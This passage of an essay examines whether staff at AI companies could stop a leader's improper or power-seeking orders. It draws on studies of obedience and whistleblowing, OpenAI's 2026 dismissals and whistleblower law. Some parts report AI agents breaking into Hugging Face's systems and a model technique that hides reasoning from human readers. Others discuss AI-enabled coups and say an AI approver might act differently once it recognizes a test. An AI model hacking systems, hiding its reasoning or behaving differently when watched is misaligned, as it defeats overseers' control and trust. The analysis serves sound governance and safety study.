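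It won't necessarily help either if the approvers discuss the request among themselves. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) reviewed 65 studies of groups whose members each held different pieces of the information needed for a good decision. These groups talked far more about what everyone already knew than about what only one member knew, and they were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the information. Approvers who meet to discuss the chief executive's account may become more confident in it without learning anything new.

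### Experts with time to consult

Participants in Asch's line-comparison experiments and Milgram's obedience experiments had to respond within seconds, in an unfamiliar place, with nobody to consult. Engineers and lawyers at an AI company, by contrast, know the subject, can take a day to think, have written rules to point to, and could find another well-paid job.

In a study by Hofling and colleagues (1966), an unknown doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses on duty and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone, but 21 of the nurses were about to comply when an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977) ran a similar study with an excessive dose of Valium, which nurses knew well, and left them free to consult colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give it. Knowledge of the drug and the chance to talk to others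 probably both contributed, but Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, so the study cannot show how much each one mattered.

Hofling and colleagues had also described the situation to other nurses and asked what they would do. Ten of 12 graduate nurses and all 21 student nurses said they would not give the drug. A company that asks its approvers whether they would refuse an improper order should likewise expect more of them to say yes than would actually refuse.

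Work in a company can also make refusal harder than it was in the laboratory. An approver who refuses has to keep working with the chief executive and perhaps ask her for a promotion, whereas a participant who walked out of Milgram's experiment never had to see the experimenter again. Frontier AI has few settled standards, so an approver's knowledge of a new model may be closer to the nurses' knowledge of the unfamiliar drug than to their knowledge of Valium. A founder who has repeatedly been right about the technology may also have earned more trust than a stranger running a one-hour experiment could.

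The laboratory percentages are therefore poor estimates for any company, and they could be too high or too low. The direction of some effects is more likely to carry over. People conform more when the answer is unclear, and they are less likely to refuse when somebody else performs the final act. Neither tendency depends much on the participants being students or strangers.

No laboratory evidence is needed to show that experts who reason flawlessly from the same false premise will reach the same wrong conclusion. Expertise and time give them the chance to test the premise. Murati, by her account, did this by checking with Kwon, which revealed the discrepancy. Her example shows that an approver can catch a false clearance, but not how often approvers do, because cases in which nobody asked the lawyers would be much less likely to come out.

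## Loyalty and the decision to report wrongdoing

An approver who discovers that the lawyers never cleared a release can refuse to sign and say nothing more, or she can report the matter to the board or a regulator. Money, fear and loyalty all affect that decision. Loyalty is a readiness to favour a person, group or cause because of one's tie to it, even to the disadvantage of oneself or others. Describing an employee as "loyal" is of little use unless we know to whom or what, because loyalty may give the same employee reasons both to report and to keep quiet.

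### Loyal to whom

Suppose a chief executive asks an engineer to change a model's training so that the model helps her with requests it would refuse from anyone else. She also tells him to leave the change out of the report to the board, which has asked to see all such changes.

If he is loyal to the chief executive as a person, he hides the change because she asked him to, whether or not he thinks it is good for the company. He may urge her in private to tell the directors, as a friend would, but if she refuses, he keeps her secret.

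Even an engineer who dislikes the chief executive may hide wrongdoing out of loyalty to his colleagues. For example, two teammates may have already done part of the work and would lose their jobs if the board found out. But another team has to certify that the training matches its documentation, and if he stays silent, their statement will be false. Whether he reports the wrongdoing may depend on which of these colleagues he thinks of.

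Loyalty to the company seems to require telling the board, since the board is the company's highest authority. The chief executive can make this less clear by saying that a director might leak the change to a rival, or that the board would delay a release the company badly needs. The engineer then deceives the board because he believes this will help the company.

An employee who is loyal to the company's mission of developing AI safely has a strong reason to report a secret change that gives one person special treatment, because the company exists to prevent that kind of change. He may still stay silent if he is convinced that the mission will fail unless the current chief executive stays ahead of less careful rivals.

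Only loyalty to the chief executive herself leads an employee to stay silent regardless of what he believes about the consequences. With other kinds of loyalty, his decision depends on those beliefs, and much of what he believes about rivals, directors and deadlines probably comes from the chief executive. Asking whether he would hide the same change for her successor can help him tell which loyalty is motivating him.

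In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that loyalty makes members of a declining organization slower to leave and more inclined to complain and try to reform it. An engineer who cares about the company may therefore be more likely to report wrongdoing internally than one who is already looking for another job, though perhaps less likely to report it to a regulator.

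### Fairness and loyalty

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff*, treat the decision to report wrongdoing as a conflict between fairness, which means holding everyone to the same standard, and loyalty, which means giving one's own people special consideration. In one of their five studies, 74 people described an occasion when they had reported unethical conduct, and 61 others described one when they had seen it and kept quiet. Those who had reported used about ten times as many words connected with fairness and justice as those who had kept quiet, who used twice as many words connected with loyalty.

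People may misremember their reasons, and someone who kept quiet out of fear would probably rather remember it as loyalty. The experiments in the same paper avoid that problem. Waytz and colleagues had some participants write in favour of fairness and others in favour of loyalty, and those who wrote about fairness were then more willing to report wrongdoing. If a short writing exercise can change people's answers, a company's leaders may be able to do the same by constantly talking about trust and the team.

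However, willingness to report is easier to influence than reporting itself. In a meta-analysis of 26 samples with 18,781 people, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) found that personal and workplace characteristics were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they had reported it.

*Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) reports two surveys on loyalty to an employer. Working adults rated how far they agreed with six statements about doing wrong for the organization's benefit, such as misrepresenting the truth to make it look good. The surveys also measured how strongly people identified with their employer, meaning how far they felt its successes and failures as their own, and how strongly they believed in returning favours. People who identified more with their employer were more willing to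 do wrong for it, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours.

Many employees of AI companies owe their company a lot. It may have given them early responsibility, a reputation and a fortune in shares. But these surveys recorded what people said about themselves at work, and a correlation between their answers can't show that identification caused the willingness.

Johnson and Umphress (2019) extended the idea to supervisors in *To Help My Supervisor*. Employees who identified with their supervisor were more willing to act unethically for that supervisor's benefit, but this tendency was weaker among those who saw being a moral person as central to who they were. This is closer to the engineer's position, although an ordinary supervisor has less influence over a whole staff than a founder.

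### Whom the chief executive appointed

Survey answers can't show whether loyalty of this kind helps actual wrongdoing succeed. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) comes closer by using data on fraud at US public companies. It measured the share of other top executives and the share of directors who were appointed during the current chief executive's tenure.

Researchers who study fraud see only the cases that somebody detected. If 10% of one group of companies commit fraud and half of those are caught, 5% of the group have a recorded fraud. If 20% of another group commit fraud and a quarter of those are caught, the recorded rate is also 5%, so the second group looks no worse although it has twice as much fraud. Khanna and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates the chance of committing fraud and the chance of detection separately.

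One study found that companies were more likely to commit fraud, and less likely to have it detected, when the chief executive had appointed more of the people around her. These chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs when the fraud was discovered. Connections through shared schools, former employers and clubs had no significant effect on fraud.

The contrast suggests that owing somebody a job matters more than moving in the same circles. This may be because of gratitude, or because chief executives appoint people who already think as they do. A chief executive who means to cheat has a special reason to choose compliant colleagues. The study cannot fully separate these explanations, but a company that wants dependable approvers has reason to worry about either. Companies have no record of who is loyal to the chief executive, but they do know whom the chief executive appointed.

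These results concern false accounts and similar offences by senior people. An engineer several levels down may never have met the chief executive, even though the chief executive formally hired everyone.

### Who exposed large frauds, and what it cost them

Employees do report their superiors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who exposed 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator.

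Employees exposed a larger share of the frauds than either of two institutions whose job includes finding fraud. But somebody else exposed most of the frauds, even though employees see far more of what happens inside a company than outsiders do. This sample also leaves out frauds that nobody exposed.

Dyck and colleagues also followed what happened to the employees whose names became known. In 82% of these cases, the employee said the company had fired them, they had quit under pressure, or their duties had changed significantly. These are the employees' own accounts, and some companies may have acted for other reasons. Even so, Dyck and colleagues were more surprised that some employees talk than that most do not.

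Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. When a company defrauds the US government, the False Claims Act allows a private person to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. These suits are common in health care because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but greater public spirit among its employees seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

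An employee who reports a dangerous AI model can seldom hope for a comparable reward. The False Claims Act covers only fraud against the government, and the SEC pays only for information about breaches of securities law. In the earlier example, the engineer with $3 million in equity would be $660,000 worse off by reporting if the chance of later exposure was 30%. A 50% chance of a $1.32 million reward would make up the difference. But rewards may also encourage people to delay reporting a problem until the reward would be larger, or to report outside the company before giving it a chance to correct the problem.

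More recent evidence suggests that retaliation is still common. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, reported in 2021 that 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. This figure does not measure how often companies fire people for reporting, because the survey also counted milder treatment and some employees may have mistaken an unrelated setback for retaliation.

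*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines whether fear of losing their jobs keeps employees silent. It compares workplace safety complaints to the federal regulator as US states changed their unemployment benefits. Complaints rose where benefits became more generous. Better benefits don't make companies treat complainers better, so the likely explanation is that employees could better afford to be fired. An AI researcher's unvested shares are worth far more than state benefits, but the same fear may operate on that larger scale.

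### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They say the reasons they were given were a pretext, and OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Neither account has been proved.

The dispute grew out of two events that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, investigate, and Korbak was the main technical contact. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to help read the agents' logs. On 1 September, The Information described a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly hid more of the model's reasoning from human readers. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak.

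According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, security staff then called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Greenblatt and the researchers all deny having been the source of the leak.

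Each of the three heard a different reason for being fired. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said that on his exit call OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email.

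On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which contains a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The letter says that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to the executive's inbox because she had once needed it for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

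The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond anything the letter described. The company denied dismissing any employee for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter about monitoring. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

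The two sides agree more on some of the facts than on what those facts mean. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak admits using Signal and calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to. Korbak may have had every right to talk to METR and still have told Greenblatt something he should not have. OpenAI may also have been strict about an unclear rule because these employees were inconvenient. The messages that might have settled the matter have disappeared.

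OpenAI's defenders can point out that, by the letter's own count, 394 employees had signed a petition for a slower pace of development, so signing it can hardly have been a firing offence. The three researchers can answer that two of them had also helped outsiders investigate the company's worst public failure, which set them apart.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October, four weeks after the dismissals, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They still wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Citing The New York Times, their letter also says that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests.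 The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

### What those who remain can conclude

When a company dismisses someone who raised concerns, the remaining staff cannot see why. They hear two different accounts, and their conclusion affects whether they will report anything themselves, even if the dismissal was entirely justified.

For the engineer in the section on equity, given her holdings and the share-price falls assumed there, reporting pays financially only if the chance that the scheme will later come out is higher than one sixth plus the chance that she would be fired for reporting. Suppose she thinks a company that punishes reporting would have a 50% chance of firing her, and one that doesn't would still have a 5% chance, by mistake or for an unrelated reason. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that her company punishes reporting,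 her risk of being fired is 20%, and reporting pays only if the chance of later exposure is above about 37%.

A disputed dismissal now raises her estimate of the probability that the company punishes reporting from one third to one half. Although she is still undecided about the company, her estimated risk of dismissal rises to 27.5%, and the threshold to 44%. The threshold would be 67% if she became certain that the company punishes reporting, but would fall to 22%, lower than before the dismissal, if the company could convince her that it doesn't. A company that dismisses someone for good reasons therefore has something to gain from explaining them, although employment law, privacy and the risk of a lawsuit discourage it from doing so.

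A dismissal can silence many staff at once because they all learn of it at the same time. In the earlier example, 200 people know about an improper order and each would report it with probability 0.02. Suppose a dismissal halves the average probability to 0.01. If people still decide independently, the chance that at least one reports falls only from 98% to 87%. But if the staff already all stayed silent together half the time, and the dismissal raises that to three quarters of the time without changing their willingness at other times, the average still halves, and the chance of a report drops from 50% to 25%.

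Unclear rules add to the effect. An employee who has to guess which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, and who could be fired for guessing wrong, will leave out things she was free to say. Wang wrote on X that she feared employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An evaluator with full access to a company's offices may still learn little if the staff have become careful about what they say.

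How much of this has happened at OpenAI is uncertain. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is in a position to know, but he is also a party to the dispute, and frightened colleagues are more likely than contented ones to contact him. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that OpenAI would express support for open debate whether or not it meant it, so employees can learn only from actions that would be hard to fake. He says one early test is whether OpenAI sets clear rules on outside contacts. But public attention might also protect employees who speak up, since a company that has just had to answer questions from Congress may think harder before dismissing anyone else.

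Earlier disputes make a new one harder to dismiss as an accident. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Listing contested cases together doesn't prove any of them, especially when people compile the list because they already distrust the company. But an employee has to decide whether to speak based on her suspicions, before she has proof.

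### Legal protection in December 2026

Whistleblower laws can make reporting safer for staff when they cover the report. They have traditionally protected people who report that someone broke the law. At an AI company, a leader's order may be dangerous but legal, because legislators have not yet written a rule against it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most computationally demanding AI models. It forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". This roughly means a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to show that it breaks any law.

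SB 53 also protects reports that the company has violated the act itself. Sayidali and colleagues leave out this protection when they criticize the act's high threshold. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company's framework requires two people to approve access to a model without guardrails, an order to skip one approval may break the law as well as the company's rules.

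But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not qualify. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include nonprofit evaluators such as METR. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell their officers and directors about the reports, except anyone accused in them.

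Congress has been considering a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former staff and contractors who report security lapses, breaches of federal law in AI work, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Such a danger need not involve a breach of the law, and could threaten far fewer than 50 deaths. Employees would have six years to file a claim but would receive no reward for reporting, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

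The bill was still pending in early November, after Grassley had tried in late September to have the Senate pass it by unanimous consent. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill as unfinished when Congress returned after the elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still trying to add rules on chip exports to it at the end of November. The Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to start again.

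A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. The directive counts an act as a breach if it is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules, so an act that complies with the letter of the AI Act may still qualify. An order that is dangerous but meets neither test does not qualify. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so an order concerning a model that the company uses only internally could fall outside the rules. A researcher in San Francisco would probably have difficulty relying on the directive in any case.

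| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover a lawful but dangerous order? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if the danger is catastrophic and the employee works on such risks |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill before Congress | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU directive and AI Act | In force | No, unless the order defeats the purpose of a listed EU rule |

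The engineer who was told to hide a training change would be in an awkward position under all three. He can see that the chief executive wants the change kept secret, but he may not know what she intends to do with it, so he may be unable to name a specific danger, let alone a catastrophic one. His position would be stronger in California if the company's published framework promised to tell the board about such changes and his job counted as safety work.

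An employee might also prefer to refuse an order. SB 53 protects employees who disclose information but does not mention those who only refuse. California's general whistleblower law protects refusal, but only refusal to take part in something illegal.

The House Democrats called the three OpenAI researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers describe their contacts with METR as ordinary work that OpenAI had assigned to them. If that is right, those contacts were not reports of the kind SB 53 protects. Concerns that the researchers raised with managers might qualify if they met the act's other conditions.

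An employee who makes a protected report still has to show that the company punished her for it. Under SB 53, she only has to show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The EU directive goes further and presumes retaliation once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm. Under either rule, a company that gave its reasons only orally would find them harder to prove in court.

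## When staff oppose their leaders

Employees don't need a whistleblower law to object to their leaders' public actions. In May 2026, OpenAI staff confronted the company over political donations by its president, Greg Brockman. By the end of September, the press was reporting that he would not pay the second half of what he had promised. Cases like this are the best evidence against the argument's third premise, that the influences staff share favour the leader even when an order is improper. The protesters objected even though they worked for the same leaders as their colleagues and presumably held the same kind of equity.

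### The super PAC dispute

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. AI investors and executives launched it in 2025, and it campaigns against candidates who favour strict regulation of AI. Brockman and his wife, Anna, promised it $50 million. Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026) reports that each had paid $12.5 million of that. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders gave another $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

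The network's methods added to the hostility. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes how a marketing agency working for Leading the Future's sister nonprofit, Build American AI, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological rise as a threat. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports, citing an employee, that OpenAI staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. Staff were also unhappy that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

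*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed the company's public answer for employees on 1 June. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that the company did not direct Leading the Future, and that no outside political group spoke for it. It also said the company had never given money to a super PAC, and it criticized "astroturfing", or passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one. Some employees were pleased. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, noted that staff could now show the post to congressional aides.

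The post left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the network a year earlier. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that OpenAI gave any money. Leamer may have been thinking of Brockman's donation as OpenAI's. That would explain the contradiction and show why staff found it hard to accept the distinction between the company and its president.

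Within weeks of the complaints, OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger safety bill, SB 315. In June, Brockman wrote on the company's Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he did not plan to donate more. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, takes the message from a New York Times report.

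Some employees had meanwhile started donating to the other side. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions, launched in June to counter the industry's political spending. Fearn recounts a WIRED report of 15 July that seven current OpenAI employees had given the PAC more than $215,000, of which $200,000 came from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. He gave another $200,000 to a group supporting Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million to defeat Bores, who narrowly lost. Fearn mentions no retaliation against the donors, and the head of one AI policy group took their openness as a sign that OpenAI's staff felt free to oppose their leaders.

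The employees' gains are harder to judge. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million, and in October it was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, Reuters found. By the end of June it had raised about 100 times as much as Guardrails Alliance. The staff can't take all the credit for Brockman's retreat either, because the public had also turned against the super PAC, and Yildirim attributes Brockman's decision to an "intense backlash" in general. But the timing and Brockman's stated reason suggest that the staff influenced him. He told his colleagues that he was stopping three months before more than 100 Democratic campaign workers publicly urged their party, in September, to refuse the group's money. The reason he gave was the effect on his colleagues.

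### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The total passed 1,200 a day later and soon reached 1,324, the figure Willison gives. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn later counted 394 signers from the company.

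One of the three, Jasmine Wang, had signed it. In a post quoted by thezvi, she put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading companies. A much larger share of OpenAI's staff, 97%, signed for Sam Altman's return in 2023.

The letter was hardly a revolt, since an OpenAI researcher who signed it was agreeing with his superiors. Its signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and two of OpenAI's most senior research leaders, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen. Anthropic announced that it supported the letter. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI predicted that the world would at some point need to pace AI development, and offered to help develop the means. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows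 for safety slowdown* (2026).

Still, the letter bears on the third premise. It shows that fear of what AI might do also unites staff, which could make them less willing to carry out an improper order. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names from the public list, even though senior colleagues had put their names at the top. Some may only have wanted to avoid publicity. But if so many hesitate to sign publicly when their leaders agree with them, more would probably hesitate when their leaders disagree.

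In another letter from 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged limits on military AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. They accused the government of playing the companies off against each other. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A public list of names counters pluralistic ignorance by letting people see who else objects.

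### Public disputes and secret orders

Google employees showed in 2018 that staff protests could work. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025.

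In these disputes, staff had several advantages that they would lack if a leader were secretly trying to seize power. The last column of the table describes such an attempt, in which the chief executive of an AI company wants a model without guardrails for a purpose she has to hide.

| | Leading the Future | "Pacing the Frontier" | Project Maven | Concealed power grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff know? | Yes, from the press and public filings | Yes | Yes, once word spread inside Google | Only the few whose help she needs, and perhaps not the purpose |
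| Did they have time? | Months | No deadline | More than a year before the contract ended | Perhaps hours, if she sets the deadline |
| Could they act together? | Yes | Yes, across companies | Yes | Only by revealing the secret |
| What did dissent cost? | Little, as far as anyone has reported | Little, though many stayed anonymous | Little for signers, though some chose to resign | Possibly a job, equity and a lawsuit |
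| Did it oppose the leaders' core interest? | Only partly | No | Only partly | Yes |

A concealed power grab has none of the features that helped the protesters. Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to opposing it because it also removes two of their other advantages. Employees who know nothing can't organize, however much time they have. An engineer who knows something must break a confidence to find out whether anyone would support him, and the first colleague he approaches may tell the chief executive. That risk could deter even an engineer who signed every public letter of 2026.

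The leaders in the public disputes also had much less to lose than a chief executive who has already misused a model. Brockman ended his quarrel with the staff by keeping $25 million, and Google gave up a contract that was tiny compared with its advertising business. Such a chief executive cannot satisfy her staff by promising to stop, and she might still face dismissal or prosecution, so she has reason to fight much harder.

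The protests are still relevant to secret orders, because they show that some of the people who might have to approve such an order have already opposed a founder, even though it was against their own interests. They also show that one report can make a difference. If the engineer tells the board or a newspaper what he knows, hundreds of colleagues who were unaware of the power grab can threaten to leave. That may not deter a leader who needs only a few days to finish, but a leader who must keep the company running for another year has to worry about it.

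### Unity for or against the leader

Companies take threats to leave seriously because AI researchers are hard to replace. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit the people they need. He thinks this fear partly explains why outside criticism has achieved so much with so little effort.

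Thinking Machines, the company Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, shows both the strength and the limits of this power. In January 2026, three senior people told her they disagreed with the company's direction and asked her to put one of them, Barret Zoph, in charge of all technical decisions. She refused and dismissed him two days later, for reasons that the two dispute. Within hours all three had accepted jobs at OpenAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Messy Human Drama*. Because rivals were making offers, the three had very little to lose by quitting. But Murati accepted losing them rather than give in, and a leader who expected to control a government soon might care even less about losing researchers.

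Staff can make a credible threat only if many of them would act on it together. Suppose that a company would fail if at least 30 of its 100 most important researchers resigned over an improper order, and that each has a 10% chance of resigning. If they decide independently, the chance that 30 or more resign is about 1 in 40 million. If they share a conviction that leads all 100 to resign in 10% of cases and none to resign in the rest, the chance is 10%.

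Correlation therefore helps staff who need dozens of people to resign at once, but it also helps a leader who needs five signatures. A united staff is a very weak check on a leader it supports, though a strong one on a leader it opposes. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff were united behind Altman. *Directionally very bad*, by Internal Tech Emails, reports that he had suggested to Murati by text message that they "get a petition of everyone saying they will quit". In 2026 some of the company's staff used their position to restrain a founder.

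A single approver has little of this power. The company may need its researchers as a group, but the chief executive needs only one other willing person with the right permission to get a forbidden request through. She can replace a reluctant approver in an afternoon without slowing the company's research.

### When leaders no longer need their staff

Davidson and colleagues argue in the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups that staff would lose even their collective power if AI systems could do their work. Even dictators have needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people could refuse, so rulers have had to keep enough of them willing to help. Sufficiently capable AI could replace them, and a leader could have it trained to be loyal to him alone. He would then need far fewer people to cooperate, and perhaps none.

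Davidson and colleagues apply this argument mainly to governments and armies, but an AI company could reach that point first because it would have the systems before anyone else. Automation would weaken three checks. If AI systems wrote and reviewed the code, a rule requiring two reviewers would no longer guarantee that two people had looked at it. A walkout would do less harm to a company that could keep working without the strikers. And fewer people would see what the leader was doing. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of 200 independent witnesses would report was 98%, but it would be less than 10% if only five people knew.

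Replacing staff with AI systems would not always favour the chief executive. If such systems could have run OpenAI in November 2023, directors who controlled them could have ignored the employees' threat to leave. If Altman had controlled the systems, he could have ignored the directors. Power would go to whoever held the systems' credentials, so it would matter more who could grant and revoke them.

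Current AI is still some way from making staff unnecessary. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervise even the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. The figure is also weak evidence of how the company would fare without its researchers, since Claude may lead the easiest quarter of the work, and the rest may depend on people who would be gone. Anthropic was still hiring rapidly.

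Other evidence suggests that people remain necessary. OpenAI announced in September that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

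These limits protect the staff's bargaining power for now, but the rise from under 1% to 26% took only six months. They also offer little reassurance about approvals, because issuing credentials for a model or checking a form against a rule is much easier than research. A company could therefore automate those steps long before it could do without its scientists, removing the person who might have refused while it still needed almost everyone else.

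### AI systems that refuse

If AI systems take over the approvers' work, companies could also train those systems to refuse improper orders. Anthropic adopted this idea in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and behave. In it, the company notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

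An AI approver would have some advantages over a human one. It owns no shares and has no mortgage or career to protect. A company can also test it much more thoroughly, because testers could give it thousands of simulated improper orders in a day. However, it might behave differently if it recognized that it was being tested.

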